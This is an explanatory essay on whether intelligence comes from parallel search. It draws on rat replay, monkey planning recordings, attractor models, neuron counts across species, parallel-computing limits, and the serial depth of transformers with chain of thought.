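When a rat stops, for instance to eat, its place cells sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a whole path in a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, propose that forward replays are rollouts. They built an artificial network to explore how a brain could use rollouts. The network has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal in a 4-by-4 maze and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points.

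At each point, the network can either move or imagine a sequence of up to eight moves, called a rollout. It draws the imagined moves from its current tendencies. If they lead to the goal, it becomes more likely to make the first of them for real, and if they don't, it becomes less likely to. Each real move takes 400 milliseconds and each rollout takes 120, so the network has to learn when a rollout is worth the time. When Jensen and colleagues forced it to do extra rollouts before setting off, its routes kept getting shorter up to at least 15 rollouts, which would take 1.8 seconds if done one after another.

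The researchers also gave the mazes to 94 people. The network did more rollouts when it was far from the goal, and people thought for longer there too. But the network's probability of doing a rollout correlated with people's thinking times at only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Distance to the goal correlated more strongly, at 0.27, and controlling for it reduced the network's correlation to 0.07. People's thinking times therefore provide little support for the model beyond the fact that longer routes take longer to plan.

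The rat data are more persuasive. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 187 to 333 neurons at a time from rats that kept returning to a "home" location in a maze. The experimenters moved the walls and the home between sessions. The replays mostly respected the current walls and passed through the home more often than expected by chance. A rat was more likely to make the first move of a replay if that replay reached the home. On trips to a location the rat did not yet know, there was no clear difference. When a rat had several replays in a row before setting off, the later ones reached the home more often, as expected if each replay improved the plan behind the next.

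A rat that already knows the way might both replay the route and take it, so the replay need not cause the choice. Some replay also doesn't look like planning. Comrie and colleagues cite replays of paths that rats rarely take, and others that resemble random routes through a familiar space. These replays may help maintain a mental map.

If some replay consists of rollouts, it closely resembles the Monte Carlo search that the LessWrong commenter had in mind, except that it isn't parallel. At the model's assumed rate of 120 milliseconds per rollout, a person who thought for five seconds could fit in about 40 rollouts, or at most about 330 imagined moves. The search model fitted to four-in-a-row examines thousands of positions per move, so rollouts at this rate could not literally carry out that search.

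### Whether motor areas prepare several movements

The best-known evidence that the brain considers several candidates at once comes from the areas that prepare movements. In 2005, Paul Cisek and John Kalaska showed monkeys two coloured spots in opposite directions. The spots disappeared, and after a delay, a colour in the centre indicated which spot's location to reach for. During the delay, neurons for both directions were active in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that prepares reaching movements. When the colour appeared, activity for the wrong direction died away. Cisek and Kalaska concluded that the brain prepares several possible actions together and that these actions compete.

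Their picture came largely from averages over many trials, which can mislead. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second when a monkey prepares to reach left and 10 times when it prepares to reach right. The neuron will average 25 whether the monkey guesses left on half the trials and right on the rest, or half-prepares both reaches on every trial.

Brian Dekleva, Konrad Kording and Lee Miller tried to separate these cases in 2018. They used electrode arrays to record many premotor neurons at once, so they could estimate what a monkey was planning at each moment of a single trial. They found one plan at a time, and the monkeys seemed to settle on one target in advance and switch if it turned out to be wrong. This is strong evidence against reading the earlier averages as two simultaneous plans, though it comes from only two monkeys. Other tasks might give an animal more reason to keep both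 options ready.

### Holding a whole plan at once

There is better evidence that the brain represents all the steps of one plan together. In a 2006 experiment by Hajime Mushiake and colleagues, monkeys planned three moves to take a cursor from the centre of a maze to a goal. Before the cursor moved, some neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex were active for a particular move at a particular step, such as "right" at the first step or "left" at the second. Neurons for all three steps were active during the same waiting period (described in Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026, *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*).

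Averages could also mislead here if the neurons for different steps were active in turn. But in 2002, Bruno Averbeck and colleagues recorded small groups of prefrontal neurons together while monkeys prepared to copy shapes such as triangles and squares. Before the monkey began to draw, activity was present for every line of the shape, strongest for the line it would draw first, next strongest for the second, and so on. In 2022, Yang Xie and colleagues showed monkeys three targets in sequence and, after a delay, had them look at the targets in the same order. The prefrontal cortex held the three positions in nearly separate patterns of activity. However, Xie's team measured calcium in the cells, which changes too slowly to rule out rapid switching between the patterns, and the monkeys had to remember the sequence but didn't have to work it out themselves.

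Holding three steps of one plan is different from holding three plans. In the earlier image of people in a room, holding the steps of one plan corresponds to many people reading parts of a single card. The choice between plans may be over by the time a monkey is waiting to carry one out. The recordings don't show how the neurons arrived at the plan, but two theories from 2026 offer possible explanations.

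### How a network can settle on a path

Kristopher Jensen, who led the work on rollouts, has since worked with another group on a network that plans without trying out paths one by one. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) call it a "spacetime attractor" in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. Each unit stands for being at a certain place after a certain number of moves. Units one move apart in time excite each other if the animal could get from one place to the other in that move. Units for different places at the same time inhibit each other, since the animal can't be in both.

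The network receives as input the animal's present location and the rewards it can expect, which can vary over time. For someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four, the two-hour units would receive a reward input for the restaurant and the four-hour units would receive one for the cinema.

When the network comes to rest, the activity *r* of the unit for place *i* after *t* moves is proportional to

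e^(*βR*(*i*, *t*)) × Σ*ⱼ* *r*(*j*, *t* − 1) × Σ*ₖ* *r*(*k*, *t* + 1).

*R* is the reward for being there at that time, and *β* sets how strongly rewards count. The first sum covers the places *j* the animal could have come from, and the second covers the places *k* it could go to next. Because the three parts are multiplied, a place must be both reachable and on the way to something good to score highly.

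A rat might stand at a fork in a maze, where the left passage leads to a room with cheese and the right passage to an empty room. The plan has two moves, and the rat can't turn back, which keeps the arithmetic short. Each option starts with an activity of 0.5, and the cheese multiplies the activity of its room by 4. In the first round, the cheese room rises to 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the empty room stays at 0.5. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2. The units for the second move then pass this support to the units for the first, so the left passage also rises to 0.8. In the next round, before rescaling, the cheese room gets 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and the empty room gets 0.2.

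| Round | Left passage after one move | Right passage after one move | Cheese room after two moves | Empty room after two moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

(The actual model adjusts all its units together in small steps, with some noise.) An exact probability calculation would stop at 80% for the favored path, because the two paths start out equally likely and the cheese makes one four times as probable as the other. The network effectively adds the same support again in every round, so activity keeps shifting until one path has nearly all of it. This is useful for an animal that has to choose a path, but the final activity is a poor measure of how much better that path was.

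If there were cheese in both rooms, the two paths would compete evenly until noise favoured one. In simulations of such a maze, Jensen and colleagues found that the network settled on one path in some runs and the other path in the rest. When one route was longer, the network reliably chose the shorter one, unless its activity began close to the longer route, in which case it stayed there. Like other settling networks, it can settle on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall.

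### Why this is not a search over separate paths

Early in the process, the units for every place the rat might reach are partly active, so the network represents many possible futures at once. It has a level of support for each place at each time, but no unit or score for a whole path such as "left, then the cheese room". A complete path appears when the units for different times become consistent with one another. This is parallel settling, although Jensen and colleagues also describe it as planning by recognition, since the connections encode which moves are possible.

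The two methods need very different amounts of hardware. If an animal has three options at each move, there are 729 paths of six moves and 531,441 of twelve. A parallel search that gave each path its own neurons would need 729 times as many for the longer plan. The settling network needs one unit for each place at each future time, so in a maze with 16 places it needs 96 units for six moves and 192 for twelve. Each additional move adds 16 units to the settling network but triples the neurons needed for the parallel search.

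Longer plans take longer to settle. In the basic version, each unit receives support only from the steps just before and after its own, so information about a distant goal must pass through every step in between. The serial depth grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of possible paths. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the brain could plan further ahead by stacking such networks, with one choosing a rough route and another filling in the details. If each level handled six steps, two levels could cover 36 moves and three could cover 216.

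The number of places is a more serious limit. Four-in-a-row has roughly 100,000 times as many unfinished positions as a human brain has neurons, so no brain could give each position its own unit, let alone one for every future move. Players might use a compressed description of the board, but whether settling still works with one remains to be shown. In an unfamiliar environment, the connections would also not yet match the possible moves. Jensen and colleagues expect a slower, explicit search to take over there, perhaps using the settling network to choose which paths to try first. This resembles how recognition and search work together in chess.

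### How much the simulations explain

Jensen and colleagues designed the first version of their network by hand, so its success shows only that the idea can work. For a stricter test, they trained general-purpose networks of 800 units to choose good moves in mazes where the reward at each place changed at every step. They did not specify how these networks should represent the future, but the trained networks developed separate patterns for separate future times. The connections between successive times resembled a map of the maze, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for maps of other mazes.

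The researchers also gave a trained network a good path and a slightly worse one. After the network settled on the better path, they stimulated one place on the worse path. Weak stimulation had no effect, but strong stimulation switched the network to the entire worse path, including steps they hadn't stimulated, much as a Necker cube flips from one interpretation to the other.

Networks trained on easier tasks, with a single fixed or moving goal, did not reliably develop this kind of representation. This fits poorly with the theory, because the goal in Mushiake's maze stayed fixed during each trial. Jensen and colleagues suggest that animals may acquire the mechanism because some tasks require it, and then use it for simpler ones too. This explanation is reasonable, but relying on it makes the monkey recordings weaker evidence for the theory than they first appear.

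Donnarumma and colleagues simulated Mushiake's task more directly. Their model has 60 neurons for the cursor's moves, four for each combination of five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) and three steps. In one 5-by-5 maze, the goal is one square above the centre and two to the left. Walls block the first move to the left or right, so activity for those two moves falls at once. "Up" and "down" compete at the first step, "left" and "right" at the second, and "up", "left" and "right" at the third. The competition ends with "up", "left" and "left" active together, much as in the monkeys. The first move gains activity fastest, although the researchers did not build that order into the model.

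The model uses message passing, in which the neurons for each step adjust their estimates using predictions from the steps before and after, as in the spacetime attractor. However, the model also starts with a set of plausible action sequences, works out where each one would lead, and scores it mainly by whether it reaches the goal. The activity of the simulated neurons is an average over these sequences, weighted by their current probability. The result therefore looks like one plan gradually taking shape, although the model is evaluating separate candidates in parallel. Three steps with five actions each allow at most 125 sequences, which is easy to manage, but ten steps would allow nearly ten million.

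Either kind of process can therefore produce activity that rises for all the steps of a plan together, so we can't determine from recordings of that pattern which one the brain uses. Neither 2026 paper contains new recordings. Donnarumma and colleagues used a model to reproduce patterns from three earlier monkey experiments, and they chose some of its features to match the data, such as how sharply neurons respond to one direction.

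Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that existing data can't test their theory but propose experiments that could. One would take animals with light-sensitive neurons and use light to activate the prefrontal neurons that represent a particular place three moves ahead. If the theory is right, the animal should become more likely to be at that place three moves later, and activity representing the steps in between should shift to a path that leads there.

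## Whether bigger brains are more intelligent

In the comments on *Why AI may not foom*, the person who had dismissed a speeded-up chicken brain added that 10,000 chickens would not make a superhuman intelligence either, even if their brains could be wired together. Joining brains adds parallel hardware, whereas speeding one up shortens each serial step. A chicken has roughly 200 million neurons, so 10,000 chickens would have about two trillion, more than 20 times as many as a person. Nobody can build such a brain, but evolution has produced mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of about 100,000. Comparing them is the closest thing in biology to a test of whether more parallel hardware gives more intelligence.

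### Counting neurons

For a long time nobody knew how many neurons different brains contain. When Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 how many a human has, most said about 100 billion, but none could name a source (*The Human Brain in Numbers*, 2009). She and Roberto Lent had by then developed a quick way to count. They break brain tissue down into a soup of loose cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that came from neurons, count a sample under a microscope and scale up. The table gives approximate counts she and her collaborators made this way. The last column covers the cerebral cortex in mammals and the pallium, the corresponding part of the forebrain, in birds.

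| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
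| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. The capybara, a rodent, has a heavier brain than the capuchin monkey but less than half as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) explains that rodent species with more neurons also have larger ones, while neuron size hardly changes among primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain is only 10 or 11 times as heavy.

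An elephant's brain is three times as heavy as a human's and has three times as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant they examined had 45. The extra neurons may help it control its trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons, and the researchers take this as support for the idea that humans owe their abilities to the number of neurons in the cortex.

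The same group had earlier proposed that ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and by that measure elephants should be far more intelligent than people. Leaving out the cerebellum is reasonable, but it means the elephant data contradicted one version of the theory before they supported another. Pilot whales may be a problem for the new version, which counts only cortical neurons. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated from sampled slices of tissue that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. Recent counts of this kind give 21 to 26 billion for the human cortex. If the whale estimate is right, either the number of cortical neurons is not enough to explain human intelligence, or pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has been able to show.

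### How well the counts predict ability

Researchers used to favour the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for a mammal of its body size. Humans have the highest score, at 7 or 8. But the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel, and capuchins score higher than gorillas even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests. When Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled laboratory tests of non-human primates in 2007, absolute brain size predicted a species' results better than the quotient did. The number of neurons in primate brains rises almost in proportion to brain size, so this finding fits a theory based on neuron numbers equally well.

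Birds allow a better test because their brains are small but densely packed with neurons. Parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight, according to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), and parrots and crows have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. If the number of neurons matters more than brain weight, these birds should be more intelligent than their brain weight suggests.

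*Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* notes that ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows did as well as great apes on a common test. In the test, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end again instead of pushing at the wall in front of the food. Birdwatchers and scientists have also published more than 4,400 reports of wild birds trying new foods or new ways of feeding. Species with more neurons in the pallium tend to account for more of these reports. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which has less to do with thinking, is a weaker predictor.

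The number of neurons in the cortex or pallium is therefore probably the best single hardware predictor of problem-solving ability, but it is far from exact. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* adapted a broad set of ape tests for eight hand-raised ravens. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, although a chimpanzee has at least five times as many neurons in its cortex as a raven has in its pallium. Either the tests are too easy to reveal what the extra neurons do, or the extra neurons do less than the theory suggests.

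Pigeons raise the same difficulty, since they have far fewer neurons than crows but can learn several of the same abstract tasks with enough training. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* cites a suggestion, from a comparison of apes, crows and pigeons, that extra neurons make learning faster and more flexible. If so, a test that records only whether an animal eventually succeeds will miss much of the benefit.

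The birds' advantage may come from speed as well as breadth. *Bird brains* suggests that small, tightly packed neurons can communicate faster because signals travel shorter distances. A crow's brain could then complete more steps per second than a monkey's, as well as do more at each step for its size.

### Larger and smaller human brains

Brain size varies much less among people than among species, but people can all take the same tests. The first study to compare brain size on scans with intelligence scores, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 students. Later, larger studies found weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24.

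A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume statistically accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, because that share is the square of the correlation. Given two people, the one with the larger brain would score higher about 58% of the time. Pietschnig and colleagues think that even 0.24 is too high, because researchers are more likely to publish strong results. But studies with better intelligence tests found a correlation of 0.31, and in one earlier analysis, researchers argued for 0.40, or 16% of the variation.

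The UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British volunteers, avoids the problem of selective publication. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, registered their analysis plan in advance and used brain scans of 13,608 participants. After adjusting for age, sex, height and ancestry, they found an association of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a two-minute reasoning test. Brain volume explained about 2% of the variation in scores beyond what the other factors explained. This is less than the 3.6% that squaring 0.19 would give, because men and tall people have larger brains. The short test is unreliable, and correcting for that raises the association to about 0.25. A later Biobank analysis, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, combined four tests, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives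 its result for 18,426 people as 0.276, or nearly 8% of the variation.

In Nave and colleagues' data, an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with about two more points on an IQ scale. The relationship seemed to weaken or disappear at the extremes of the sample, so there is no good reason to extend it to a brain twice the normal size, where it would predict a gain of about 30 points. Brain volume had almost no relationship with reaction time, though the reaction test was not very reliable.

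Men's brains are considerably larger than women's on average, but the sexes barely differed on any of the Biobank tests. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features, such as women's thicker cortex, compensate for the difference in volume.

The cause of the correlation is also hard to determine. Education might change the brain, or people with good schools and health care might have both larger brains and higher scores. James Lee and colleagues reduced this problem in 2019 by comparing siblings, who usually grow up in the same home. The sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error, so a larger brain probably helps a little. But these studies measured brain volume, not the number of neurons, and Nave and colleagues' total included the fluid in and around the brain. Pietschnig and colleagues consider it unlikely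 that neuron numbers alone explain why some people are more intelligent than others.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The best argument that hardware made humans intelligent combines the neuron counts with a claim about how the cortex works. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that human brains have about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain of their size, and about three times as many as gorilla or orangutan brains. In the 1950s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle discovered that cells in the cortex are arranged in similar vertical columns, and he later proposed that the columns all do the same basic job. If every part of the cortex learns in the same way, humans may be more intelligent simply because they have more of it. One LessWrong commenter speculated that the essential "software" for general intelligence evolved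 long before humans, who mainly added a record number of neurons.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a later essay on the same forum, makes the case in more detail. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, far more than the genome could specify individually, so evolution must have built large areas by repeating a simple pattern and left the rest to learning. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The area developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues process the echoes partly in their visual cortex.

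These experiments show that one sensory area can take over from another. It is a bigger step to conclude that the cortex plans or reasons with the same procedure it uses to see, and the essay acknowledges that the same areas appear in the same places in nearly every brain. The units that make up the cortex also differ among mammals. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 11,000 neurons under each square millimetre of the elephant's cortex, compared with 80,000 in humans and 123,000 in squirrel monkeys.

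Others think that evolution changed particular parts of the human brain, most often naming the prefrontal cortex because of its role in planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts it at nearly 30% of the human neocortex, compared with 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small monkeys, citing measurements by the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. But a team led by Herculano-Houzel found that the prefrontal region has the same relative volume and share of neurons in humans as in other primates, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. The studies may disagree partly because they draw the region's boundary in different places. Even if the proportions are the same, the connections within the region could differ.

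Birds provide evidence for both sides. Their pallium is arranged in clusters rather than layers like the cortex, but the 2025 *NSF Workshop Report* describes signs of column-like circuits in the pallium's sensory areas, which suggests that different brains can evolve similar ways of processing information. However, *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have an enlarged relay between the pallium and the cerebellum that other birds lack. Comparing parrots with pigeons therefore means comparing wiring as well as brain size.

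### Culture and childhood

People in the Stone Age had brains about as large as ours but no writing or algebra, so extra neurons don't explain the difference between what they could do and what we can. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about claims that human brains can build toys a thousand times as neat as a chimpanzee's, arguing that hunter-gatherers can't build them either because they lack the "software" that other people get from education.

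Children benefit from other people's knowledge very early. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 105 children aged two and a half, as well as chimpanzees and orangutans, the original version of the tests later adapted for ravens. On social tasks, such as copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about a third of the time. On tasks involving space, quantities and causes, the children did no better than the chimpanzees, although the children's brains were more than twice as large. People clearly pull ahead on physical problems too when they are older, and these results suggest that this is partly because they are so good at learning from one another.

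Culture may also have made large brains possible. In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel argues that other primates can't get enough energy from raw food to support many more neurons, and that our ancestors escaped this limit by inventing cooking. If she is right, brains and culture grew together, and we can't credit human intelligence entirely to either one. Childhood poses a similar problem, because birds that spend longer developing after they hatch tend to have more neurons in the pallium, but they also have longer to learn from their parents.

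A cleaner test would add neurons to an animal without changing its upbringing. Lei Xing and colleagues came close in 2021 by giving mice a gene, found only in humans, that makes the cortex produce more neurons. The mice grew a larger cortex and were better at updating what they had learned when circumstances changed. This is evidence that the extra neurons caused the improvement, but the gene may have had other effects, and remembering where to find something is very different from reasoning.

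### What the extra neurons might be doing

Even if extra neurons make an animal more intelligent, they may not do so by testing more candidates, since they could also help under the other three accounts of thought.

Getting a brain's neurons to work together on one problem is harder in larger brains. According to Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution*, the number of neurons that send fibres through the white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, grows in proportion to *N*^0.841, and the average length of those fibres in proportion to *N*^0.242, where *N* is the number of neurons in a primate's cortex. A cortex with ten times as many neurons therefore has only about seven times as many with long-distance fibres, and the fibres are on average about 1.7 times as long. This suits work that small groups of neurons can do locally. It could suit a parallel search if each group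 had its own candidate, but comparing the results would still require long-distance communication.

If larger brains search more widely, they should represent more alternatives at once. Rats have about 31 million neurons in the cortex and rhesus macaques about 55 times as many, but in the recordings of both animals facing two options, activity alternated between the two. Those experiments used different tasks and recorded from different parts of the brain, so the results are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison would be to record from the same area in several species while they choose among five or ten options.

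## What parallel computing theory says about speeding up search

Brains of different sizes also differ in wiring and upbringing, so we can't determine exactly how much extra hardware helps by comparing them. We can calculate this for an idealised search. The calculations don't depend on whether people actually search, but if intelligence is a parallel search, they limit how much we can expect from a bigger brain or computer.

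### How much further a search can look

If every step offers *b* options, there are *b*^*d* different sequences of *d* steps. A program that has time to examine *N* sequences can look log *N* / log *b* steps ahead, and doubling its hardware adds log 2 / log *b* steps. With ten options per step, a program can look six steps ahead by examining a million sequences and 6.3 steps ahead by examining two million.

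| Options per step | Extra steps from twice the hardware | Extra steps from 1,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (a typical chess position) | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |

If the 10,000 chickens from the LessWrong exchange chose what to do by searching among ten options per step, joining their brains perfectly would let them look only four steps further ahead than one chicken could.

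If a heuristic rules out all but two of the ten options at each step, the program that examines a million sequences can look 20 steps ahead. Without the heuristic, looking that far ahead would take 100 trillion times as much hardware. Each doubling of the hardware also adds a whole step instead of 0.3, so a good heuristic makes extra hardware more valuable. But if the heuristic keeps the best option 95% of the time at each step, the best sequence survives all 20 steps only about 36% of the time.

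### Many tries at one problem

Extra hardware can also run more full attempts at a problem in parallel. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time. With a one-in-a-million chance, 100 attempts do so only 0.01% of the time, and reaching 63% takes a million attempts. Parallel attempts can therefore make occasional success reliable, but they help little when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. They also require a verifier to identify a successful attempt.

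An average success rate can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a program solves 1% of attempts overall because it has a 2% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. A hundred tries per problem would then solve about 43% of the problems, compared with about 63% if every problem had a 1% chance. No number of tries would solve more than half.

Independent attempts work especially badly when a solution takes many steps. If it takes ten steps and a random guess gets each one right 10% of the time, one attempt in ten billion will succeed. A solver who can check each step before taking the next needs about ten guesses per step, or 100 in all, but has to take the steps in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in predicting how a process will unfold. A computer could guess the whole course of events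 at random and check every step in parallel, but the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the process. For 60 steps with two possibilities each, that number is about a billion billion.

Many search programs make random choices, so their running time varies from run to run. Running several copies at once and stopping when the first one finishes can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the times vary.

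| How the run times vary | Average with one copy | Average with ten copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has already taken | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 |
| Every run needs nine minutes, plus a random extra time that averages one minute | 10 minutes | 9.1 minutes | 1.1 |
| Half the runs take one minute and half take 1,000 minutes | 500.5 minutes | 2 minutes | about 250 |

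The last speed-up is more than tenfold only because running a single copy without restarts is an inefficient way to use one processor. If the program gave up after a minute and started again, it would need only two minutes on average. One processor can always imitate ten by giving each run a turn, so whenever ten processors are more than ten times as fast as one, the serial program could have been faster.

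The second case resembles Markov chain Monte Carlo. If one chain takes nine steps to lose most of the influence of its starting point, as in the cake example, each of a hundred chains started from the same point also takes nine steps.

### Work that processors can't share

Most programs do some work that one processor has to finish before the others can continue. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely this limits the gain. If a fraction *s* of the work is serial, *N* processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

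1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 minutes, and five of those minutes are serial. A thousand processors finish the other 95 minutes of work in about six seconds, but the job still takes just over five minutes. The speed-up is 19.6, and adding more processors can't raise it above 20.

One participant in the LessWrong exchange thought that a smart person with 100 days would do better on most tasks than 100 smart people with one day. Amdahl's law supports this. If 5% of a 100-day job is serial, 100 people need about six days to finish it rather than one.

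In 1988, John Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people usually buy a bigger computer to do a bigger job. A machine with 1,000 processors could spend five minutes on serial work and the next 95 on parallel work. One processor would need about 95,000 minutes for the same job, so the speed-up is 950. Gustafson's argument applies well to search, because a program with more processors can examine more sequences in the same time. But when each step has ten options, examining 950 times as many sequences lets the program look just under three steps further ahead.

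Neither calculation includes the time needed to move information between processors. In a billionth of a second, light travels about 30 centimetres, and a modern processor can complete several basic operations. A machine with 1,000 times as many processors, spaced the same distance apart, is at least ten times as wide, so its messages have further to travel.

Communication can slow even a search that needs very little of it. Suppose one processor takes 1,000 milliseconds to evaluate all the candidates. Several processors can divide up the candidates, then find the best one by comparing their results in pairs, with each round of comparisons taking one millisecond. With 64 processors, the evaluation takes 15.6 milliseconds and the comparisons take six, for a total of about 22. The total falls to about 11 with 1,024 processors, but rises to about 12 with 4,096. This delay would hardly matter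 in a search that lasted an hour, but it would repeatedly slow one that had to exchange results every few milliseconds. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend building processors that are faster and spend less time moving data, as well as using more of them.

### Problems that seem inherently serial

Following a shell game, like long addition, looks more serial than it is. In the game, someone hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps the cups many times. A viewer follows the swaps one by one, but 512 people could work out the effect of 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. In the first round, each person would combine two consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups. In the second, half of them would combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement was left.

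This works because three cups have only six possible arrangements, so the effect of any number of swaps can be described very briefly. The method fails for a large electronic circuit in which each gate needs the outputs of earlier ones. A summary of half the circuit would have to cover every combination of signals that might reach it, and 100 signals have about 10³⁰ combinations.

Complexity theorists call finding such a circuit's output the circuit value problem. It belongs to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is also P-complete, meaning a computer can easily translate every other problem in P into a circuit of this kind. If anyone found a method for evaluating all such circuits in few rounds with a reasonable number of processors, every problem in P would parallelise well. Most researchers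 think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Liu and colleagues argue that problems like this are common. One of their examples is Rule 110, a pattern of black and white cells in which each cell's colour depends on three cells in the row above. Eight simple rules let the pattern imitate any computer, so there is probably no general shortcut for working out a distant row. The same is true of colliding balls. They conclude that adding parallel hardware isn't enough for many important tasks, which also need more steps in sequence.

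They acknowledge that their argument is about the worst case. A parallel method may work for most cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. They go too far when they suggest that even grade-school maths problems are likely to be inherently serial because such problems resemble arithmetic circuits. P-completeness is about how difficulty grows as circuits become very large, but a typical grade-school problem has fewer than ten steps. Known methods can also evaluate even a long calculation in few parallel rounds if each intermediate result feeds into only one later step.

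### How many steps a transformer takes

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but it can't start until the layer below has finished. A model with 80 layers therefore goes through 80 rounds to produce one token, whether the question is easy or hard.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that if the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, a circuit of constant depth can do everything that one such pass can do. The circuit's gates count how many of their inputs are on. If the standard beliefs about complexity are right, a single pass can't exactly solve large enough instances of P-complete problems, such as solving systems of linear equations. They suggest, more speculatively, that any design that is equally easy to run in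 parallel will have similar limits.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can still solve some very large problems. To find out whether two towns are connected by road, a system can first work out which towns are within two roads of each other, then within four, then eight. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this kind of doubling. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for 128 towns, and 80 for 2.1 billion. Without extra layers, the model's width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. These figures describe what a transformer could do with the right settings, which training may not find.

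A model can also get more serial steps by writing out its reasoning, because it reads each token before producing the next. A chain of 1,000 tokens from an 80-layer model can contain up to 80,000 serial steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the benefit depends on how the chain's length grows with the input's length. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. One that grows in proportion to the input's length lets the model follow a shell game of any length, and one that grows as a fixed power of the input's length lets it solve every problem in P.

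A model can also do more computation without writing anything. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies blank tokens, which let the model do more work in parallel, and repeated layers, which let it take more steps. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of models with repeated layers, describes the two as complementary.

| Method | What it adds | What the model could solve with the right settings |
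|---|---|---|
| A single pass | Nothing | Only problems that a constant-depth circuit can solve |
| Blank tokens | Breadth | All problems of that kind, but no others |
| Blank tokens and repeated layers | Breadth and some serial depth | All problems that parallelise well |
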